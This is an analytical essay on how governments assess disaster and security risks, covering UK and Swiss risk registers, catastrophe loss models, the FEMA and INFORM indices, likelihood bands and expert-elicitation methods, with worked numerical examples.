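The UK government used to reassess its risks together, in rounds. It based the 2023 register on an assessment completed in 2022, so parts of the evidence were at least a year old when the public saw them. Since the *National Risk Register 2025* (UK Government, 2025), departments have updated individual risks on a rolling basis, and outside experts still challenge the updates. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office (2025) also made continuous assessment of the country's resilience the first objective of its plan for emergencies.

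Rolling updates let a department revise an entry when new evidence appears, such as an inspection that finds a serious weakness in the water network, without waiting for the next round. The public version still appears only at intervals. Digital resilience failure, for example, entered the public register two years after the CrowdStrike outage, though it may have been in the classified assessment earlier.

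One advantage of a round over rolling updates was that everyone revised their estimates at the same time. Water treatment and pumping need electricity, so if energy officials decided that their worst-case power failure would last five days instead of two, the water scenario might need to change too. In a round, the water officials would already be revising their entry, but under rolling updates somebody has to notice the connection and ask them to. Otherwise the matrix will show a new estimate for power beside an old one for water based on different assumptions.

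The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the method to include the guidance on vulnerable people, make the analysis more robust and consider several scenarios for each risk. It plans to apply the results from 2027. If departments adopt the new method only as each risk comes up for revision, the matrix will for a time combine scores from the old and new methods.

### Planning for common consequences

Once the scores are final, officials plan mainly for the effects that many risks share, which they call common consequences. For example, the same plan for delivering water can be used after a flood, a burst main or a cyberattack.

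Suppose officials have these three scenarios, and each person needs ten litres a day:

| Scenario | People without water | Duration | Water needed per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 50,000 | 21 days | 0.5 million litres | 10.5 million litres |
| Burst main | 300,000 | 5 days | 3 million litres | 15 million litres |
| Cyberattack | 100,000 | 60 days | 1 million litres | 60 million litres |

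The burst main has the largest daily demand, so it determines how many tankers the country needs. The cyberattack determines how long the operation must be able to continue. A planner who combined the two worst figures, 300,000 people for 60 days, would prepare to deliver 180 million litres, three times what any of the scenarios needs. If the planner keeps the two requirements separate, one fleet and one set of drivers can cover all three disasters.

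The planner also has to know less about the future, because the tankers will be useful even if the supply fails for a reason that nobody put on the list. The government can therefore accept a representative list, and an error in the likelihood of one cause may do little damage to the plan. The government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for the same reason.

The government also checks these preparations. Officials collect the demands of the worst-case scenarios in the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, and the National Capabilities Assessment compares them with 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies. In 2026 the government for the first time set up a dedicated team to challenge that assessment. The government says it is dealing with the systemic problems that emerged, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how large those problems are.

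Planning for consequences does little to prevent a disaster. Water tankers don't make a main less likely to burst or keep an attacker out of a control system, and they don't replace repairs, which differ by cause. Infosecurity Magazine describes the register's scenario for a cyberattack on water supplies, in which the water company can no longer monitor or control its systems and recovery could take months. The company would need computer specialists as well as tanker drivers.

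Planners can also count the same resource more than once. In the example, a tanker fleet sized for 300,000 people is enough for the flood or the burst main alone. If both happened together, 350,000 people would need water, and the fleet would fall short by half a million litres a day. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) made a broader criticism in *Are we ready?*, judging existing plans "largely out of date" because they address one emergency at a time, when several could happen together or trigger one another.

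The government has begun to respond. In its guide to the 2026 register, it asks infrastructure companies to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed at the same time. It has also promised independent panels to examine preparations for crises that affect the whole system, and ran a pilot in December 2025. By July 2026 it had not launched the full programme, so the committee's criticism of existing plans still applies.

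### Local and specialist assessments

In England, 38 local resilience forums each produce a community risk register for their area. These registers add local detail, such as which reservoir a county should worry about, that the national scenario for a loss of water doesn't include. According to the government, flooding, interruptions to water supply and pandemics consistently rank high in all the registers, but other priorities vary. Derbyshire pays particular attention to the safety of reservoirs and dams, while Cumbria is concerned with fuel deliveries to rural communities and the satellite signals used for navigation.

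The Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* describes a further step in London. London's register sets out what nationally recognised risks mean for the capital, and the borough of Hillingdon then works out what the risks in London's register mean locally. Welsh officials and the four Welsh forums developed a classified register for Wales that adapts the national risks to local conditions. Scotland is developing a separate assessment.

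Local planners don't have to estimate the chance of a pandemic themselves, because the national assessment gives them one. They also inherit any mistake in the national scenario, unless someone with local knowledge catches it. Since 2024 the government has assessed how well the forums could respond to particular emergencies, including a disruption to water supplies, and says this has revealed gaps between local and national planning. The Lords committee wants the forums to have clear legal responsibilities and sustainable funding, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

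Specialist agencies add detail on particular kinds of risk. The UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), published on 11 June, is the agency's first and uses techniques from the national assessment. It covers the most significant threats to health over the next five years, including infectious diseases and environmental hazards. For the national register, officials need a pandemic scenario they can compare with a flood or a power failure, and the 2026 scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Health planners need to know more about which infections could cause a pandemic and what would make them worse. The UKHSA found that respiratory infections with pandemic potential were the greatest risk, and that antimicrobial resistance would strongly affect how much harm several other health risks did.

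### Who checks the owner?

A department that scores its own risk has reasons to score it too high or too low. A high score for losing drinking water may help officials argue for more money, but it may also raise questions about why the department let the water network become so vulnerable. Officials might sincerely believe whichever score suits their department.

A risk's owner has even more discretion over the scenario than over the scores, because the owner proposes what counts as "reasonable". Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* calls this subjective and open to government bias. It claims that officials chose the influenza pandemic scenario in the 2020 register according to what was reasonable for the National Health Service to plan for. If so, they let the country's capacity to respond influence their estimate of the danger, which was meant to show whether that capacity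 was enough. The article doesn't establish how common this is.

If a central team did the work instead, it would have less reason to protect the department's reputation, but it would know less about water and would depend on the department for most of its evidence. Having an independent panel challenge the department's scores is a sensible compromise. Its effect is hard to judge from outside, because the published scores don't show which ones changed after a panel objected, or by how much.

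Consistency is hard to judge for the same reason. Accidental loss of drinking water scores 5 for impact, while a cyberattack on water infrastructure scores 3, although the attack could disrupt water and wastewater services for a large population and take months to repair. Perhaps the accidental scenario affects many more people, or the two panels applied the scale differently. The cyberattack may also not have been scored separately, since all three new cyberattacks have identical scores, which match the position of the single number, 11, that represents cyberattacks on the matrix. Officials with access to the classified assessment can find out which explanation is right, but a hospital deciding how much water to store has only the public register.

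## How are hazard, exposure and vulnerability combined into one estimate?

Each position on the British matrix represents one scenario. For floods, storms and earthquakes, specialists can often estimate the losses from the whole range of possible events. They do this with a catastrophe model, a computer model that insurers also use to set premiums.

### From hazard to loss

Modellers first estimate how often a hazard of each strength occurs. Then, for each of many events, from common to very rare, they multiply the value of each building the event reaches by the share of that value lost, and add up the results.

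Take a city where every home is worth €300,000, and where engineers have studied three floods:

| Flood | Yearly chance of a flood at least this large | Homes reached | Share of value lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10-year | 10% | 500 | 5% | €7.5 million |
| 1-in-100-year | 1% | 4,000 | 20% | €240 million |
| 1-in-500-year | 0.2% | 10,000 | 40% | €1,200 million |

Larger floods reach more homes and put deeper water in each. The largest flood here reaches 20 times as many homes as the smallest but costs 160 times as much.

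Plotting each loss against its yearly probability gives a loss curve. The expected annual loss is the area under this curve:

Expected annual loss = ∫₀¹ L(p) dp

Here L(p) is the loss that the city has a probability p of reaching or exceeding in a year. We can see why the area equals the average by dividing the €1,200 million into 1,200 slices of €1 million. The city has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the 240th slice and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing the last one. The average number of slices lost per year is the sum of all 1,200 chances, and that sum is the area.

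With straight lines between the three points, the calculation is short:

| Part of the curve | Range of yearly probability | Average loss | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10 to 1-in-100 | 9% | €123.75 million | €11.14 million |
| 1-in-100 to 1-in-500 | 0.8% | €720 million | €5.76 million |
| Rarer than 1-in-500 | 0.2% | €1,200 million | €2.40 million |
| Total | | | €19.3 million |

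This excludes floods smaller than the 1-in-10-year flood and assumes that the rarest floods cause no more than €1,200 million of damage. Multiplying each of the three losses by its probability and adding the results would give only €5.55 million, because that leaves out the floods in between.

The straight lines are a strong assumption. They imply that a 1-in-30-year flood would cost about €180 million. If engineers studied that flood and found a loss of €60 million, the expected annual loss would fall by more than a quarter, to €13.9 million, even though the river and the homes had not changed.

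Because the terms multiply, a change in one of them passes straight through to the result:

| Change | Expected annual loss | Loss in a 1-in-500-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| None | €19.3 million | €1,200 million |
| Halve the damage rate in every flood | €9.6 million | €600 million |
| Double the homes reached by every flood | €38.6 million | €2,400 million |
| Do both | €19.3 million | €1,200 million |
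| Build a wall that stops floods up to the 1-in-100-year level | €8.2 million | €1,200 million |

The wall does nothing about the largest flood, but only the curve shows this. If the wall and halving the damage rate cost the same, a city that looked only at the average would choose the wall. Modellers therefore need to publish the curve along with the average.

### The Swiss earthquake model

An earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurs in Switzerland about every 50 to 150 years, so the country has little experience of destructive earthquakes from which to calculate an average loss. In 2017 the government asked the Swiss Seismological Service to build a national earthquake risk model with the federal offices for the environment and civil protection. The service released the model in early 2023. *The Earthquake Risk Model of Switzerland, ERM-CH23* (Papadopoulos, Roth and colleagues, 2024) describes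 it.

The hazard part starts from Switzerland's official 2015 model of where and how often earthquakes occur. The team left out earthquakes below magnitude 4.5 because they rarely matter to engineers. Soft ground strengthens shaking, and many Swiss cities stand on soft ground beside lakes and rivers. The team therefore mapped this effect across the country, using recordings from seismic stations and data on rock type, slope and bedrock depth.

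For exposure, the team used a database of more than 2.25 million buildings, with the location, value and number of occupants of each. The buildings are worth CHF 2.9 trillion and their contents another CHF 0.8 trillion. The number of occupants is an average over time, so the model does not distinguish between an earthquake at night and one during working hours.

Vulnerability took more guesswork, because the database did not record how well each building would withstand shaking. Surveyors inspected samples in six towns, and the team used the results to predict the construction type of all other buildings from features such as age and height. Fairly weak shaking starts to damage walls of rubble stone or old brick, while reinforced concrete walls withstand more. Only a small fraction of Swiss buildings date from after 2003, when earthquake rules entered the building codes. The team also had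 to use foreign repair costs, multiplying Italian costs by 2.73 and American ones by 1.4 to match Swiss prices.

The team then simulated 4.48 million separate years. For each simulated earthquake, the computer calculated the shaking at every location, the damage to the buildings there and the total loss. These totals gave the loss curves:

| | Average per year | Exceeded once in 200 years | Exceeded once in 1,000 years |
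|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to buildings | CHF 245 million | about CHF 10 billion | about CHF 37 billion |
| Deaths | 7.6 | about 300 | about 1,700 |

Damage to contents adds CHF 28 million a year. On average, earthquakes also injure about 60 people and force about 1,080 from their homes each year.

Hardly any actual year has losses close to these averages. By the area method, losses so large that they are expected no more than once in 200 years account for at least CHF 77 million of the CHF 245 million, or nearly a third. For deaths, the share is more than a third. A government that relied on a few decades of its own earthquake loss records would therefore probably conclude that the risk was much smaller than the model's estimate.

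The model also distinguishes places with many buildings from places with strong shaking. Bern and Zurich have some of the highest total losses, largely because they have so many buildings. Losses are highest as a share of building value in the mountain canton of Valais, where earthquakes are more frequent and many towns lie on soft valley ground. An official who ranked cantons by total loss would therefore fund different ones than an official who ranked them by share of value lost.

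All these figures are very uncertain. Changing only the formula for the strength of shaking can alter the estimated average building loss about fivefold, and the estimate for deaths by as much as 35-fold. Most deaths happen in collapsing buildings, and engineers know least about collapse and about shaking close to an earthquake's source.

Other models of Switzerland give very different averages for building damage: €55 million in a European model and $785 million in a 2015 United Nations assessment. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between their model and the European one to the European model's lower estimate of what Swiss buildings are worth. Exposure made a large difference here, even though it looks like the easy part of the calculation because it consists mainly of counting and pricing buildings. The team had no recent Swiss disaster to test its model against,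 so it relied on comparisons with other models, checks that the results looked reasonable, and two panels of independent experts.

The model estimates losses only for buildings, their contents and the people in them. It leaves out damage to power, water and transport, as well as fires, landslides and interrupted business. Switzerland's 2020 risk report ranked earthquakes third among the country's risks, behind electricity shortages and pandemics, but officials can't use this model to find out how long an earthquake would cut off the electricity.

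### Indices: FEMA and INFORM

A model like the Swiss one takes years to build and covers one hazard. Governments and aid agencies that want to compare many hazards or places often use an index, which combines existing statistics into a score.

The National Risk Index of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the American disaster agency, is partly a loss model and partly an index. It covers 18 natural hazards in every American county and in smaller areas called census tracts. FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) gives these formulas:

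- Risk = expected annual loss × community risk factor
- Expected annual loss = exposure × yearly frequency × historic loss ratio

The historic loss ratio is the share of the exposed value that a typical event has destroyed in the past. In FEMA's example, a county has $28.21 billion of buildings and 3.9 hail events a year, each of which destroys about 0.003 per cent of the buildings' value. Building losses therefore come to $3.47 million a year. Adding farm losses and the monetary value of deaths and injuries brings the total to about $3.66 million.

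This method produces an average but no curve. It suits hail, which is frequent and leaves plenty of records. FEMA warned that counting past events makes it hard to estimate losses from rare, severe ones. The rare hazards it named included earthquakes, hurricanes, tsunamis and volcanoes, and only earthquakes had good enough data on the probability of future events.

The community risk factor then adjusts the loss for the people who live there. FEMA divides a score for social vulnerability, which reflects such things as poverty, age and disability, by a score for community resilience, the ability to prepare for and recover from a disaster. It converts the result into a factor between 0.5 and 2, most commonly 1. The same expected damage in the hail county could therefore give a risk of anything from $1.8 million to $7.3 million, depending on the county's social scores.

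FEMA (2025) updated the index's data in December 2025 and moved it into its online Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for members of Congress, describes the same three components: expected loss, social vulnerability and resilience. But FEMA had replaced the source of the social vulnerability scores with a Census Bureau product that its own working group had found unsuitable in 2022. Officials said the new source was suitable and fitted the administration's priorities better.

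The change gave more than half of all counties a different social vulnerability value. According to GAO, FEMA never tested how much the change altered the final risk scores. GAO recommended a sensitivity analysis, which reruns a calculation with different inputs to see how much the result changes. FEMA's parent department rejected the recommendation, saying that it had already done such an analysis and that no further updates to the data were planned. GAO replied that FEMA had compared only the vulnerability ratings. Users therefore can't tell how much of a change in a county's risk since the previous edition comes from the new source.

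The INFORM Risk Index compares the risk of humanitarian crises in 191 countries. The United Nations Development Programme has coordinated INFORM since January 2026, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre leads the scientific work. The latest edition dates from the middle of 2026. Each country gets three scores from 0 to 10, and INFORM's *Methodology* combines them like this:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × vulnerability^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

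This is a geometric mean, a kind of average that falls to zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a country without hazards, or one that could cope perfectly, is scored as having no risk. The cube roots keep the result on the same scale from 0 to 10, but they also reduce the effect of changing any one score. In the flood calculation, doubling the homes in the city doubled the loss, but doubling a country's hazard score from 4 to 8, with the other two scores at 4, raises its INFORM score only from 4 to about 5.

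Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) tested the index in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*. They work at the same research centre as the index's developers, who invited the audit. They recalculated the 2024 edition 5,000 times, varying the weights, the method of filling in missing data and the averaging formula. Only 17 of the 191 countries usually ended up in a different risk class. This is good evidence that the classes don't depend much on these technical choices, though the recalculations don't test whether the classes predict crises.

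The audit also found that scores for coastal floods, earthquakes and cyclones had almost no relationship with the final result. Conflict and other human hazards largely determined the hazard score, and poverty and weak institutions affected the rest. Japan had the highest score in the world for natural hazards, 8.3, but an overall risk of only 2.3, which counts as "low". This suits an aid agency deciding where people will need outside help, since Japan can pay for its own recovery, but it would be a poor guide for a Japanese official preparing for an earthquake.

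Class names can also mislead. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) reports a score of 5.3 and a "medium" risk for the Philippines. The country had the same score in the 2024 edition, but its risk was classed as "high". INFORM seems to have moved the boundary between the classes, so a reader who compared only the labels would wrongly conclude that the Philippines had become safer.

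### What a social score can and cannot mean

The damage rate in the flood example is a fraction of something measurable. Multiplying the number of homes by the euros per home and the damage rate gives an estimate in euros, which someone can check against the repair bills after the next flood. A social score has no natural unit, so when it is used as a multiplier, the result depends on how someone chose to scale it.

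FEMA acknowledged that knowledge of how such indices relate to the harm people experience "is limited". It considered several ranges for the factor and chose 0.5 to 2, partly because that was close to what earlier versions had used. No disaster data ruled out another range it considered, 0.2 to 5, which would have made the most vulnerable community's factor 25 times the least vulnerable one's instead of four times.

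The factor could be read as a forecast that vulnerable communities will lose more than the expected annual loss suggests, which researchers could test against later disasters. But the historic loss ratio already comes from real losses, including those of people in badly built homes, so the factor may count some of the same vulnerability twice. This reading also makes the totals odd. If FEMA spreads communities evenly over the distribution it describes, two-thirds of them get a factor above 1 and the average is about 1.17. The risk values, which FEMA gives in dollars, would then add up to more than the losses it expects, unless those losses were concentrated in the more resilient places.

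The factor is better read as a measure of how much a loss matters. A family with no savings or insurance may lose less money than a rich one but take far longer to recover. Giving its losses more weight is reasonable, but that makes the factor a value judgement. It counts a dollar lost in the most vulnerable community as much as four dollars lost in the least vulnerable, and nobody can establish that four is the right number by measuring floods or hail.

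The choice between dividing and subtracting scores can also change which place appears worse off. Suppose one county scores 20 for social vulnerability and 10 for resilience, and another scores 90 and 50. Dividing vulnerability by resilience gives 2 for the first county and 1.8 for the second, so the first appears worse off. Subtracting resilience from vulnerability gives 10 and 40, so the second appears worse off. Both methods are plausible ways to represent resilience offsetting vulnerability, and the scores alone don't show which is correct.

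Social scores can still help officials decide where to look first. If two counties expect the same flood damage but one has many more poor and elderly residents, it makes sense to check that county's evacuation plans first. Officials shouldn't use the adjusted damage figure to decide whether a flood wall is worth its cost, because the wall will prevent the unadjusted amount of damage. If they want to give more weight to poorer residents, they can do so openly as a separate step.

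### The climate panel's framework

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses the same three terms without a formula. In its 2014 assessment, it described climate risk as the result of hazards interacting with the exposure and vulnerability of people and ecosystems. Vulnerability here means a tendency to suffer harm and includes sensitivity to a hazard and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt.

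The panel's next assessment, published in 2021 and 2022, added that responses to climate change can create risks too. For example, the flood wall cuts the city's expected annual loss from €19.3 million to €8.2 million, but it could also encourage building. If people feel safe and build twice as many homes behind it, the expected annual loss rises to €16.3 million and a 1-in-500-year flood costs €2.4 billion, twice as much as before the wall. A catastrophe model can easily calculate this, but only if someone remembers to change the number of homes when adding the wall, and the IPCC's emphasis on interaction is a useful reminder to do so.

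The framework gives climate scientists, engineers and health officials a shared way to sort the causes of harm, but not a shared way to measure them. They have the most trouble with vulnerability, which even the IPCC has redefined. In its 2007 assessment, vulnerability depended partly on how much climate change a system was exposed to, but since 2014 the IPCC has treated exposure as a separate term. Someone who multiplied a vulnerability score from an older study by exposure could therefore count exposure twice.

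Different sectors can share much of the information about hazard and exposure. A housing department and an electricity company can use the same flood map to find the depth of water, and both can count the assets in the flooded area. They can't share a damage rate in the same way. An average of 20 per cent damage across 4,000 homes is meaningful because the homes are alike and most would still be partly usable. An electricity substation may work normally until the water reaches its equipment and then stop completely, so a 20 per cent damage rate would describe a condition it is never in.

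Vulnerability also depends on the hazard. An old brick house may be dangerous in an earthquake but safe in a pandemic, where vulnerability depends on people's age and immunity. For a cyberattack, it depends on how well a company maintains its software. Assessors can't use a vulnerability figure from one of these fields in another without first deciding what the two have in common.

The indices avoid this problem by using measures that don't depend on the hazard. INFORM scores vulnerability from general conditions such as poverty and inequality, and counts physical weaknesses under hazard and exposure. This makes the scores easy to reuse. The IMF's *Climate-Driven INFORM Risk Indicator*, for example, limits the hazards to climate-driven ones and keeps the other two dimensions. But a general score can fail to show who is most at risk from a particular event. According to Shafiq, Muhammad and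 colleagues (2025), in *The modification of risk assessment ranking when considering the female population*, the original index may have overlooked the specific vulnerabilities of women and children.

An essential service may be vulnerable to a hazard that doesn't reach it. A hospital on a hill is not exposed to the flood in the example, so a catastrophe model of buildings would give it a loss of zero. But if it gets its electricity from the flooded substation, it may have to close once its generators run out of fuel. Its engineers can say how long the fuel will last, but they need the electricity company to tell them how long the power will be off.

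## How are likelihoods set when there is little record?

Engineers can use decades of measurements to estimate how often a river floods. A government also has to judge the likelihood of a solar storm or a chemical attack, for which it may have no data from its own country.

### Where a likelihood can come from

The strongest evidence for a hazard's likelihood is usually a long record of that hazard in the country itself. If a river has flooded a town 12 times in 120 years, 10 per cent is a sound estimate of the yearly chance, provided the climate and the river haven't changed much.

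Records become less useful as events become rarer. Suppose a disaster has not happened for a century. Its yearly chance could still be 3 per cent, because at that rate about one century in twenty would pass without it. That is 14 per cent over five years, so a century without the disaster is compatible with any British likelihood score from 1 to 4. Officials would need about 7,500 years without an event to show from records alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a risk belonged in the lowest band.

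Physical and engineering models can estimate the likelihood of events with little or no record. The Swiss earthquake model simulates millions of years of earthquakes. For technical failures, engineers often use a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses its cooling only if the grid fails, which happens once in ten years, and both backup generators fail to start, which each does one time in 50. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02, or once in 25,000 years. Engineers can have plenty of data on the parts even if the plant has never had this accident. But the estimate still depends on the tree being complete. If one grid failure in 100 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the accident happens about once in 1,000 years.

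Assessors can also count events abroad. If 50 comparable countries have had five such disasters in a century, that is five in 5,000 country-years, or one per country every 1,000 years. But deciding which countries are comparable is difficult. If only 25 of them resemble the assessors' own country, and all five disasters happened in those 25, the estimated likelihood doubles to one per country every 500 years.

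Expert judgement is the weakest source of likelihoods, though assessors rarely use it alone. In Switzerland, the Federal Office for Civil Protection takes preliminary likelihoods from the scientific literature for solar storms, from expert committees for nuclear accidents, and from models for earthquakes and heatwaves. Other experts then confirm or change these figures. Where no preliminary figure exists, the experts set the likelihood by judgement alone.

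This order has exceptions. A good model of today's climate may predict heatwaves better than a long record from a cooler century.

### Bands and periods

British officials only have to place each risk in a likelihood band, which is easier than estimating an exact probability. The bands give the chance over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for attacks, so the same score means a different yearly chance for attacks than for the other risks. If P is the chance over n years, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

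| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.6% | above 13.4% |

An attack with a 5 per cent chance over two years would have a 12 per cent chance over five, if its yearly chance stayed the same.

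The choice of period can change a likelihood score by itself. When the Cabinet Office commissioned an outside review of its method in 2021, the public register covered risks that could occur in the next two years, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. On today's bands, a once-in-50-years storm has a 4 per cent chance of occurring over two years, which would score 3, and a nearly 10 per cent chance over five years, which would score 4.

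When likelihood bands are wide, people can often disagree about the record and still put a risk in the same band. Historians usually count five respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2025, which gives about a 21 per cent chance of another within five years. Counting only those of 1918 and 2020, on the view that the others were not severe enough, gives about 9 per cent. Both figures fall in the 5–25 per cent band, where the UK government places its pandemic scenario. Counting only 1918 gives 4.5 per cent, which falls in the band below.

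The bands are harder to use for attacks. British intelligence analysts express likelihood in standard phrases, each standing for a range of percentages, and the UK government matches these phrases to its scores. "Highly unlikely" corresponds to a score of 4, but the lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5 per cent and therefore scores of 1, 2 and 3. An analyst who knows only that an attack is a remote chance can't choose between those scores, even though a risk at the top of score 3 is 25 times as likely as one at the top of score 1.

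Switzerland uses eight likelihood classes, each covering roughly a threefold range. The highest is for events that happen at least once in 30 years, and the lowest is for those rarer than once in 30,000 years. Britain gives its lowest score to every natural hazard or accident rarer than about once in 2,500 years. The finer Swiss scale is useful only if someone can tell a 5,000-year event from a 20,000-year one. The Federal Office describes a 5,000-year event as having happened a few times worldwide and a 20,000-year event as having only isolated known cases, which gives assessors little basis for telling them apart.

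### The Swiss workshops

Six to 25 experts attend each Swiss workshop. They receive the scenario beforehand, discuss it at the workshop, and agree on assumptions, such as the area affected. Each expert then writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. This reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears.

The organisers enter the experts' estimates in a spreadsheet that shows the lowest, highest, mean and median. The experts justify their figures, starting with whoever gave the lowest and highest. This order is sensible because someone with an unusual figure may know something the others don't. The experts can then revise their estimates, and if they can't agree, the organisers use an average or the median. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, learn how far they differ, and estimate again.

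The choice of average can matter. Suppose six experts think a disaster happens once in 50, 100, 100, 200, 300 and 3,000 years:

| Method | Result | Swiss class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the years | once in 625 years | 300–1,000 years |
| Median of the years | once in 150 years | 100–300 years |
| Mean of the yearly chances | once in 123 years | 100–300 years |

One expert's estimate moves the average number of years between disasters into a rarer class, even though the other five experts all think the disaster happens at least once in 300 years. Averaging the yearly chances instead gives more weight to the experts who think the disaster is common. The office does not publish the individual estimates, so readers can't tell whether a published likelihood reflects close agreement or an average of very different views.

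Writing the estimates down protects the experts from influence only at the start. They then defend their figures in front of colleagues, and a confident speaker may persuade the others for the wrong reasons. The office tries to prevent this by choosing people with varied backgrounds. Of the experts who contributed to the 2025 analysis, 68 per cent worked in the public sector, 26 per cent in the private sector and 6 per cent in universities.

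Separate groups can also use the scale differently. A group may be made up mostly of cautious people, or lack someone with essential knowledge. The office therefore holds consolidation workshops, where experts from different fields compare the results across hazards. In 2020 the experts reviewed only attacks, but for the 2025 analysis they covered every hazard in three workshops. They could raise or lower a score by at most one unit.

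This limit stops a brief discussion from overturning the specialists' work, but it also prevents the workshop from correcting a large mistake. Suppose specialists estimate that an event happens once in 2,000 years, and the reviewers find good evidence that it happens once in 150 years. If one unit means one likelihood class, the reviewers can move the event only to the class for 300 to 1,000 years. Many reviewers also took part in the earlier workshops, so they understand the scenarios well but may share the original group's assumptions.

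### Why Switzerland doesn't give attacks a probability

The Federal Office gives each scenario for terrorism, unrest, cyberattacks or armed conflict a plausibility index from 1 to 5 instead of estimating its probability. It reasons that the people responsible are unpredictable and respond to changes in security, and that there are too few past cases for statistics.

The index is the average of two scores. The first is for intent and ability, and is based on intelligence about possible attackers and on similar attacks anywhere in the world, including foiled ones. The second is for feasibility, which covers technical needs, such as equipment and knowledge, and operational needs, such as people, money and preparation time. The Federal Intelligence Service alone judges the intelligence for most of the scenarios, so the other experts have to accept much of the result on trust.

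Averaging the two scores can hide a very low score on one of them. An attack that would be easy but that nobody shows any sign of wanting to carry out could score 5 for feasibility and 1 for intent. Its index would be 3, the same as for an attack that scores 3 on both. An attack needs both a willing attacker and a workable method, so a very low score on either should probably count for more than it does in an average.

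Nobody can convert the index into a yearly chance. An attack with an index of 4 is more plausible than one with an index of 2, but not necessarily twice as likely, and the index doesn't refer to a specific period. The office therefore draws two diagrams, one for attacks and one for all other hazards. Readers can compare the damage across the two diagrams, but not the heights of the risks.

The drawback of this caution is that it keeps attacks out of the ranking of Switzerland's greatest risks. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* ranks the top ten by expected loss per year, with pandemics and electricity shortages far ahead of the rest. An attack could not appear in this ranking, however serious it was, because calculating an expected loss requires a likelihood.

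British officials start from similar evidence but express the likelihood as a percentage. The Cabinet Office considers that percentage comparable with the likelihood of a flood and plots both on one matrix. The two governments disagree about whether the evidence can support this comparison.

### The argument over terrorism probabilities

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism. Terrorists, unlike generators, can gather information and compare options before deciding what to do.

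Suppose a building has ten entrances, and on any given day each has a 10 per cent chance of being unguarded. An attacker who chose an entrance at random would get in 10 per cent of the time. But the chance that at least one entrance is unguarded is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. An attacker who checked them all first, and went ahead only after finding a way in, would succeed almost every time. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an attack by 10 per cent would badly underestimate the chance of a successful attack.

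Brown and Cox argued that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't. For example, the analysts may know that attackers check the entrances, but not that one is unguarded today. They can't work out what the attacker will do, because they can't tell this situation from one in which every entrance is guarded, and the attacker can.

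This is a strong objection to multiplying separate estimates as if the attacker knew nothing, but a weaker objection to using any number at all. An analyst who knows that attackers check the entrances can calculate the 65 per cent without knowing which entrance is open.

One reason to put numbers on likelihoods is that governments have to divide their money between terrorism and other dangers. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, published an argument that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards to human life, while recognising the unusual fear it causes. If officials refuse to estimate a likelihood, their budgets will still imply one. Suppose a security measure costs €50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that would cost €2 billion. On cost alone, the measure is worth buying only if the chance of an attack in a given year would otherwise be above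 5 per cent. Ministers who buy it are acting as if the chance were at least that high.

This calculation also avoids part of the dispute, because analysts only have to judge whether the chance is above or below 5 per cent, which they may be able to do even when they can't choose between 0.1 and 1 per cent. They would still need to check that the measure prevents attacks rather than moving them to another target.

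Analysts can also give a range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a method for estimating how much artificial intelligence could help cyberattackers. In a Delphi study of one scenario, cybersecurity experts gave a confidence interval for each factor. A computer then draws a value for each factor, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. This is better than a single figure, which hides the uncertainty, but the range will be too narrow if the experts are overconfident or the model leaves out an important way to attack.

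The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* recommends that governments base decisions about all kinds of risk on impact and preparedness, "with less focus on likelihood". That works well for equipment with many uses, such as water tankers. It helps less when a government must choose between a flood wall and better airport security, because each protects against only some risks, and which is worth more may depend on how likely those risks are.

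### How accurate are the experts?

*Toward the validation of a National Risk Assessment against historical observations* (Spada, Burgherr and Hohl, 2019) compared expert estimates for three Swiss scenarios with the historical record. It used Bayesian analysis, which combines an initial estimate with later evidence. The estimates and the record were "overall in good agreement", although the record did not support all the assumptions the experts built into the scenarios.

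The Federal Office cites this work as scientific validation of its method, but that overstates what the work shows. The comparison works only for hazards with enough past events, as Spada and colleagues acknowledged. Experts can consult the record for those hazards, so it is not very surprising that their estimates agree with it. This agreement is little evidence of how well a workshop estimates the likelihood of something that has never happened in Switzerland.

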